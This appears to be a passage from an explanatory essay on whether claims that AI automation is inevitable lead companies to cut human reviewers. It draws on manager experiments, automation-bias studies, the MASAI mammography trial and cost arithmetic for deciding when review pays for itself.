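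Managers who heard that AI replaces workers pulled back from AI, whereas a simple version of the inevitability argument implies that they would hurry to buy it. Their response looks a little like reactance, but they may just have learned something unwelcome about AI. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

The labor video also lowered managers' planned team sizes by 0.2 standard deviations. That fits the survey finding that companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI, except that these managers also wanted less AI. Merritt and colleagues suggest that general uncertainty may explain this. They asked about the three most common occupations on each team, so their results can't show whether managers would have cut the people who check AI output.

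The participants were supervisors and managers, from first-line to senior leaders, recruited from an online panel. They reported their intentions within minutes of watching a video, and nobody checked whether they acted on them. The labor video also presented displacement as a possibility supported by evidence, so the experiment tests the effect of a warning about AI rather than a claim that nobody can stop it.

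### Two related experiments

The vendor's claim that every insurer will soon automate is about both what must happen and what others do. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) tested how the second affects people in Britain. Participants imagined being new employees at a consulting firm who had to choose between asking a senior analyst for help and using an AI tool. They then read which one they had chosen and that the client disliked the result. They reported more regret if they had used the AI tool, but the difference was smaller when everyone around them used one.

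A wish to avoid regret may also affect the executives who told surveyors they feared falling behind. An experiment on inevitability therefore has to keep the number of other adopters the same in every group, or it may measure only the effect of this wish.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, studied a choice closer to a decision about human review. In the summer of 2026 they surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. In an earlier round, about 73 percent of respondents had been chief executives or board members. Some managers imagined a lasting need for extra capacity for standardized tasks, and others imagined one for complex tasks that required judgment. Those who considered complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, and rated human oversight 0.15 points more important.

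The managers evidently took the work into account, as the "good enough" explanation predicts. But a manager can rate oversight as very important and still not budget for anyone to do it. Also, Rost and Stephany varied the task, not how inevitable automation seemed.

### An experiment on the number of reviewers

No published experiment appears to vary how inevitable automation seems and then measure decisions about human review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on human oversight as largely conceptual or focused on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

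The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask managers who set staffing levels to run a claims department like the hypothetical insurer's. The department has already bought the AI agent, which settles 1,000 claims a week and overpays 20 of them by an average of $600. Eight examiners check the payments, and each costs $80,000 a year. The researchers would give every manager these facts and randomly assign each manager one version of the forecast.

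| Group | What managers read about the future |
|---|---|
| Inevitable | Four in five insurers will stop checking these payments within three years. Your department will stop too, whatever you decide, and you can choose only when. |
| Open | Four in five insurers will stop checking these payments within three years. Your department can stop or keep its examiners for as long as you choose. |
| No forecast | Nothing |

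Each manager then decides how many of the eight examiners to employ next year and which payments they must approve in advance. Managers are asked about advance approval because they could keep all eight examiners but move them to audits after payment. The figures are chosen to make the decision close, since examiners who caught every overpayment would save $624,000 a year and cost $640,000. Researchers could pay managers a bonus based on wages and overpayments in a simulated year, so that careless answers cost them money.

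Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of claiming that managers have no choice, because the agent, its error rate, the wages and the number of rival insurers are the same. The third group shows whether the inevitable version lowers the number of examiners or the open version raises it. If answers typically vary by about two examiners, 250 managers in each group would be enough to detect a difference of half an examiner four times out of five. Rost and Stephany recruited more people than that, as did Merritt and colleagues.

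Managers who read the inevitable version may also infer that the agent is about to improve. The researchers should ask every group afterward how many errors they expect it to make next year. If managers who read the inevitable version expect fewer errors than the others do, part of any cut in examiners could be a reasonable response to that expected improvement. The researchers should also ask whether the managers believed the forecast, since reactance might lead those who doubted it to keep more examiners.

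If the first two groups kept the same number of examiners, that would be only modest evidence against the inevitability explanation, because managers have heard such claims for years and another paragraph may have little effect, just as the productivity video had little effect on managers who were already optimistic. A large insurer could run a longer test by using the two wordings in the planning instructions for different regional departments and counting examiners a year later. But with 30 departments in each group and the same variation, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half examiners per department or more.

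## Trials of whether human review improves decisions

Even if claims of inevitability lead managers to employ fewer examiners, that is a mistake only if the examiners improve decisions. The strongest case for removing them is that they may make decisions worse. Suppose an AI agent gets 20 of 1,000 payments wrong, and the examiners correct 10 of those but change 15 correct payments to wrong ones. The insurer then makes 25 wrong payments instead of 20, pays its customers later and has to pay the examiners as well. Dismissing the examiners would then be right, even if managers did it for a bad reason.

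### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them improved results where people outperformed AI, but made results worse where AI outperformed people. If that pattern holds, human checks will make results worse in more cases as AI improves.

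Most of those experiments used older systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built AI agents that find and read new experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had drawn 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included a score for AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination is at about the 36th percentile of the better one's scores.

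This is a serious argument against having a person in every decision at a company whose AI already outperforms its staff. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI combination, because researchers can tell whether people or AI are better only from their scores, which are affected by luck. If people and AI are equally good and researchers measure each 50 times, the higher average will be about 0.08 standard deviations too high by chance. That can explain only a small part of the gap.

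The enormous differences among the experiments are a bigger problem. Some involve creative work rather than decisions, so the average may not apply to an examiner who approves payments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which suggests that a company could gain by changing what its reviewers do. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

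### Automation bias and diagnosis

A reviewer with automation bias may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Training in AI does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had such training. Half received error-free advice from a language model and half received flawed advice. Flawed advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with error-free advice. Because both groups received advice, this difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

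In *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), more than 200 physicians in Spain treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had classified as either very sensitive or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians gave the treatment and saw the results, which showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they often trusted the system anyway. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will learn from experience where a system goes wrong.

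These experiments are a good reason not to rely on reviewers, but a weaker reason to remove them. Without reviewers, every error takes effect, including those they would have caught. Justifying removal also requires evidence that reviewers overturn correct decisions or cost more than they save.

Reviewers may also have much less knowledge to draw on than the system they check. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. It starts with little information, chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. It does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

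Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. In an earlier study of emergency diagnosis, an OpenAI model scored 67 percent and physicians 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

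The physicians in Microsoft's study worked alone on simulated cases, without the specialists they could have consulted in a hospital. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers compared AI with physicians but did not compare it with physicians who review AI's diagnoses, which is a more important limit for decisions about human review.

MAI-DxO got about 52 of the 304 complex cases wrong. If physicians were as likely to solve those cases as any others, they would know the answer in about 19 of them. If the system failed mainly on cases that everyone finds hard, they might know almost none. They would also have to recognize when they were right and the system was wrong. A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis at every disagreement would lower accuracy to 36 percent. On these figures, a general physician shouldn't make the final diagnosis in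 such cases, though one who could order another test or call a specialist might still be useful.

### Whether required review protects bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can do harm even when the reviewers are merely ineffective. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment on each decision, which is more precisely called human review.

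The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green finds that most research contradicts this. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges disagreed with an algorithm, they often detained defendants it had recommended for release. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

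Yet the promise of a human check reassures lawmakers and the public, so an agency can adopt a system they would otherwise reject. When the system fails, the employee who approved its output is blamed rather than the leaders who bought it. Green thinks an agency should repair or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. By this argument, the hypothetical insurer's two remaining examiners do harm by approving 1,000 payments a week, because their approval makes the agent look safer than it is.

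One reply is that people sometimes review well. Green mentions a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of a child welfare algorithm's errors. The 2024 meta-analysis also found gains where people were better than AI. The 2026 update found that people improved more over working alone when the AI provided explanations. Explanations may therefore help more than they used to, though this finding doesn't show that people got better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

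Another objection is that removing human review doesn't make anyone examine a system more carefully. Australia and Michigan stopped having employees check individual debts or fraud findings, and each kept a badly flawed system running for years. Even a weak check might have caught some of the systems' errors.

Green still doesn't want governments to rely on algorithms alone. Under Green's proposal, agencies would have to justify each system in writing, with evidence that any proposed human review works, and get approval through a public, democratic process before using it. That could have exposed Robodebt's income averaging. But the paper that went to Australia's Cabinet misdescribed the scheme, so written justifications can become a formality unless outsiders can check them.

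### Radiology and the MASAI trial

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because he thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since 2016. Mayo is only one hospital group, but breast screening programs in several countries are also short of radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that radiologists' workload will increase because guidelines now recommend screening for more age groups. Hospitals can need more radiologists even if AI reads scans well, because demand for scans can grow faster than AI saves time. A forecast of what AI can do is therefore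 a poor guide to how many people a hospital will need.

Breast screening is a good test of human review because many programs already have two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The second may catch a cancer that the first missed. Most women screened don't have cancer, so double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time for each cancer found.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some second readings of mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so every examination still had at least one human reader.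 The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

After 80,033 women had taken part, the researchers checked whether the new method was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates at that point of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that AI missed more cancers.

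The later results were better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent and increased detection by 29 percent, without a significant rise in false alarms. Sending every examination to one radiologist instead of two would have cut the workload by about half, so the AI evidently sent most of them to one.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
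|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a method misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a reduction, but the difference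 was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening program can use AI to safely drop many second readings, but weaker evidence that the second reader was useless. The trial had no group in which two radiologists both worked with AI, so the extra cancers may have come from the AI's help and not from the new division of work. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists with AI as an independent third reader outperformed the usual two radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A program with enough radiologists might prefer that arrangement. The MASAI researchers think their results could justify using AI, particularly where staff are short.

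The result also applies to a particular version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, the older version would have left about one in eight of these cancers to a single reader, and the newer one about one in fifteen. The update looks like an improvement, but a screening program would need to check the threshold again to confirm that.

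### When review pays for itself

The MASAI trial measured errors and workload separately, but most companies have to weigh one against the other. As with checking purchase orders, review is worth doing when the errors it catches would cost more than the review does, leaving aside cases where reviewers override correct decisions.

Suppose a company gets 2 percent of its refunds wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors, and each error costs $400. Review then saves an average of $4 per refund (0.02 × 0.5 × $400). If it costs $3 per refund, the company gains an average of $1 on each by keeping it.

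Now suppose a vendor forecasts that the error rate will fall to 0.5 percent. At that rate, review would save only $1 a case, less than the $3 it costs. But if the company drops review while the error rate is still 2 percent, it loses $1 on every case even if the forecast is correct, because it gives up $4 to save $3.

A company can also keep review too long. In this example, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 1.5 percent. If the rate falls steadily from 2 to 0.5 percent over three years, it reaches 1.5 percent after one year. At 1,000 cases a week, a company that drops review immediately loses about $26,000 over the first year, while one that keeps it for all three years wastes about $104,000 in the last two. When AI is improving quickly, dropping review too late can therefore cost more than dropping it too early. But if the error rate stays at 2 percent, the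 company that dropped review loses about $52,000 every year.

Wrong overrides weaken the case for review. If reviewers also overturn one correct decision in 200, and each of those mistakes costs the same $400, they add nearly $2 of losses per case. Review is then worth about $2 and still costs $3, so the company should drop it even at the present error rate, or find better reviewers. The rule also leaves out harms a company doesn't pay for, such as a customer's distress at a false accusation, and legal duties that may require a human check whatever it costs.

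### Removing review on evidence

To justify removing review with evidence, the company would need a trial on its own cases, with reviewers who are good at catching errors. Suppose they recheck 1,000 decisions and find five errors. If they catch every error, the company can be about 95 percent sure that the true error rate is below 1.1 percent, which is under the threshold of 1.5 percent. If they catch only half, the true rate could be as high as 2.1 percent, which is above the threshold. The company could measure the share they catch by planting known errors among the cases.

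The company should also set the error threshold before it sees the results, because managers who have already promised the savings will be tempted to accept whatever the error rate turns out to be. A forecast can help them decide when to run the trial, but the decision to drop review should depend on the measured rate rather than a date in the budget, since the system may not have improved by then.

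Finally, the company needs to be able to restore the approval step after dropping it. It could keep auditing a random sample of cases, and bring approval back for any type of case in which errors rise above the threshold. That requires software that lets someone switch approval back on, and enough people who still know how to do the work. Klarna could recruit freelancers when it wanted more people in customer service, but specialists are harder to replace. A screening program that followed MASAI's method could send more mammograms to two radiologists the next week if it started missing cancers. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, there would have been fewer radiologists to read them, and training new ones would have taken years.
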